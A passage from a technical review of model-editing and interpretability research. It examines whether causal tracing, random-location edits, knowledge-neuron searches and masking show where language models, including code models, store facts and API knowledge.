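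The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked almost perfectly in every layer but the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure there, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Success on reworded prompts is a better test of tracing. There the layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 percentage points, a larger gain but still not much help to someone editing a model.

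Tracing added at most 0.3 points when Hase and colleagues tested removing facts, although it might be expected to help more with removal than with replacement, since removal seems to require finding the original. It added only 0.2 points for replacing the 74 facts whose tracing scores were concentrated in a few layers. The largest gain in any of their main experiments was 3.2 points, in an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as tracing.

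They tentatively suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't dismiss tracing as a way to study how information moves through a model. Tracing also helped show which token matters, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens. All their facts were short English statements, so the results may not carry over to code.

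### Random places, once the edit is good enough

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) compared edits at chosen places in a model with edits at random ones. It studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, another general model, using 817 questions that people often get wrong. The model has 1,024 attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. An existing method picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each. With this method, editing the chosen heads worked clearly better than editing any of 16 random sets of the same size.

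That is the control missing from the NumPy masks, and the chosen heads passed it. But the method had calculated the fixed vectors from the same activations it used to choose the heads, so the vectors may have suited those heads especially well. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set, a rank-one LoRA update restricted to its heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as unrestricted training, but editing the random sets often did too. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were as effective as unrestricted training, and none of the five had looked promising in the original search.

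Comparing an edit at a chosen place with the same edit at random places can mislead if the edit suits the chosen place better. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and it may be easier to shift from many places than a single API call is. Still, Gu's group got a similar result on a much narrower target in code models, where patching random neurons corrected all 450 wrong tokens in their benchmark.

### Neurons for grammar

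Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used Dai's method for finding knowledge neurons to look for grammar instead of facts. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The search identified the second neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Silencing it also made other plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which were not used in the search. By the standard that Dai's group applied to facts, BERT stores the plural in this neuron.

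Yet silencing the located neurons rarely changed which word BERT rated as more likely. In a test with pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, and in three similar tests it fell by less than 3 points. Silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of which tokens occur together, which they don't regard as knowledge, and that the rest of the model determines the final prediction.

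They also found that a ROME edit could change a model's answer to one wording of a fact but not another. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. If ROME had rewritten the only copy of each fact, both answers should have changed. Perhaps the model stores each wording separately, and ROME found the right place for one of them. Even then, the edit would not show where the whole fact is stored. Separate storage would also fit the trouble that edited code models have with new programs that need the same API.

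Hase's group suggests that a better understanding of how a model works may not always show how to edit it. Niu and colleagues object that the failures come from looking only at feed-forward layers, and they expect a fuller account that includes attention to help with editing.

### Layers borrowed from other models

Locate-then-edit methods' scores on the two benchmarks that check edits to code knowledge against reference answers provide little evidence about where the knowledge was stored, because neither benchmark study used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in its own models. Both used layers that earlier studies had chosen for other models, namely layer 5 for ROME and layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT and PMET.

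Li and colleagues skipped causal tracing because earlier work, presumably Hase's, had found a negligible correlation between tracing results and editing success, whereas Lin and colleagues skipped it because earlier benchmarks had already used it to find the key layers.

The first reason justifies skipping tracing, but not borrowing layers that other researchers had found by tracing. If tracing is a poor guide, researchers should try several layers and compare the results. The second reason holds only if the key layers have the same layer numbers in models of different depths. Lin's group did try other layers in preliminary experiments, which makes a badly chosen layer a less likely explanation for the poor scores, but the paper gives no figures for those experiments.

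ROME's failure on deprecated APIs therefore applies only to edits at layer 5. It doesn't show that these models store API knowledge in some other layer, or that the knowledge is too spread out to edit. A successful edit at layer 5 wouldn't have shown that the knowledge was stored there, either.

Xue and colleagues traced CodeLlama before choosing layer 19 for their transcoder. They also built versions with a transcoder at layer 10 or 23, and making the same corrections in those would test whether the choice of layer 19 matters.

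### Why editing inactive units had to fail

Xue's group also ran an experiment that seems to show which transcoder units hold the relevant knowledge. They simultaneously corrected four kinds of translation error that affected 140 programs. Updating only the 34 most active units repaired 34 programs (24%). Updating the 16,237 units that were inactive for all four corrections repaired two (1.4%). The group concludes that a few highly active units carry most of the relevant information.

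Simple algebra predicts most of this contrast. The transcoder's output for the edited key k* is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by the activation of its unit:

Wk* = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + k₃w₃ + …

If the edit adds a vector d to each column, the output changes by

k₁d₁ + k₂d₂ + k₃d₃ + …

An inactive unit has k = 0, so its term is zero however large d is. Updating all 16,237 inactive units therefore leaves the output for k* unchanged, and the model makes the same mistake. This would be true even if those units stored all the model's knowledge of D. The two repaired programs don't contradict this, because other programs can activate some of the updated units.

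Weakly active units are at a similar disadvantage. With u = C⁻¹k*, as in ROME's formula, an update restricted to some of the units closes this share of the gap between the current output and the intended one:

share = (sum of u·k over the updated units) / (sum of u·k over all units)

Suppose C is the identity and the only active units have activations of 1 and 0.1. Updating the first alone closes 1 / 1.01, or 99%, of the gap, and updating the second alone closes 1%. In one of Xue's tests, on array declarations, updating 28 weakly active units along with the inactive ones repaired nothing, but ROME had probably assigned those 28 units very little of the change.

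A larger change makes up for a weak activation. If the editor adds ten times the gap to the second unit's column, the output for k* is exactly right and the first unit is unchanged. We did the same with neuron 2 in the toy layer. Since editing any active unit's column can produce the new answer for the edited case, we can't tell from success on that case which unit produced the old answer.

The repairs to other programs are more informative. Writing a few corrections into 34 units fixed 34 programs, so these units must respond similarly to many programs with the same kinds of error. Knowing this helps an editor choose units whose correction will spread to the right programs. However, the correct D syntax came from the edit, and the experiment doesn't show where the model's mistaken habit came from. A stricter test would choose other active units, enlarge their updates until they closed the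 whole gap, and compare the repairs and the damage.

### Leaving layers out

AdaLoRA-L, which skips layers that are important for every API, provides better evidence that it matters which layers are edited. Its specificity in Qwen2.5-Coder was 88.1%, compared with 49.2% for AdaLoRA. Lin and colleagues interpret this gain as a sign that their method accurately identifies where a model stores its knowledge of each API.

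Some of the gain probably comes from training fewer layers, whichever they are, since specificity fell when the group increased the number from 1 to 10. The study has no comparison with randomly chosen layers, but some layers are safer to edit than others, since specificity also rose when the group excluded more of the general layers while keeping the number of trained layers fixed.

Storage is only one possible reason that editing a layer works. AdaLoRA-L's scores measure how easily a small change to a layer makes the model write `torch.linalg.svd()`, so a layer can score high even if the model's use of `torch.svd()` doesn't come from there.

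The experiment with excluded layers also counts against a single storage place. Excluding up to 12 layers presumably forced AdaLoRA-L to train different ones, but effectiveness hardly changed, so the models could apparently learn the new call in several different sets of layers. Portability did fall, however. In the MENT and FiNE experiments, too, random neurons were usually enough to install an edit, but carefully chosen ones helped it spread to related inputs. The location of an edit seems to affect how far it spreads and what it disturbs more than whether it works.

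### Why a masked model may keep an ability

Masking tests whether a model needs certain neurons. It can lead to the opposite mistake of ruling out neurons that did support an ability, because the model may keep the ability after losing them. After masking, CodeGen kept about two-thirds of its accuracy on NumPy calls, and BERT kept nearly all of its accuracy on plurals.

One possible reason is redundancy, meaning that other parts of the model were already supplying the same answer, as the copy of neuron 1 did in the earlier example.

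Another is self-repair, in which other parts contribute more once something is missing. Suppose a later neuron raises the score of "svd" to 4 whenever it is lower. For the input (2, 1), "svd" normally scores 7, so this neuron does nothing. Masking neuron 1 removes 6 points, which lowers the score to 1, and the later neuron then adds 3. The final score is 4, only 3 below normal and still ahead of the 1 for "linalg". Someone who studied only the intact model on this input would see no sign that the later neuron can affect "svd".

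Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup neuron because most transformers rescale the internal vector before each layer. Removing one large component therefore makes the remaining ones larger in the input to later layers.

An experimenter can distinguish pure redundancy from self-repair by recording what each remaining part contributes before and after masking. Some contributions grow under self-repair, while all stay the same under pure redundancy. The published results for NumPy and for plurals cover only the models' predictions, so they fit either explanation. If a model still wrote `torch.svd()` after losing the neurons thought to store it, the experimenter would need this comparison to tell whether the search had picked the wrong neurons or other parts had taken over.
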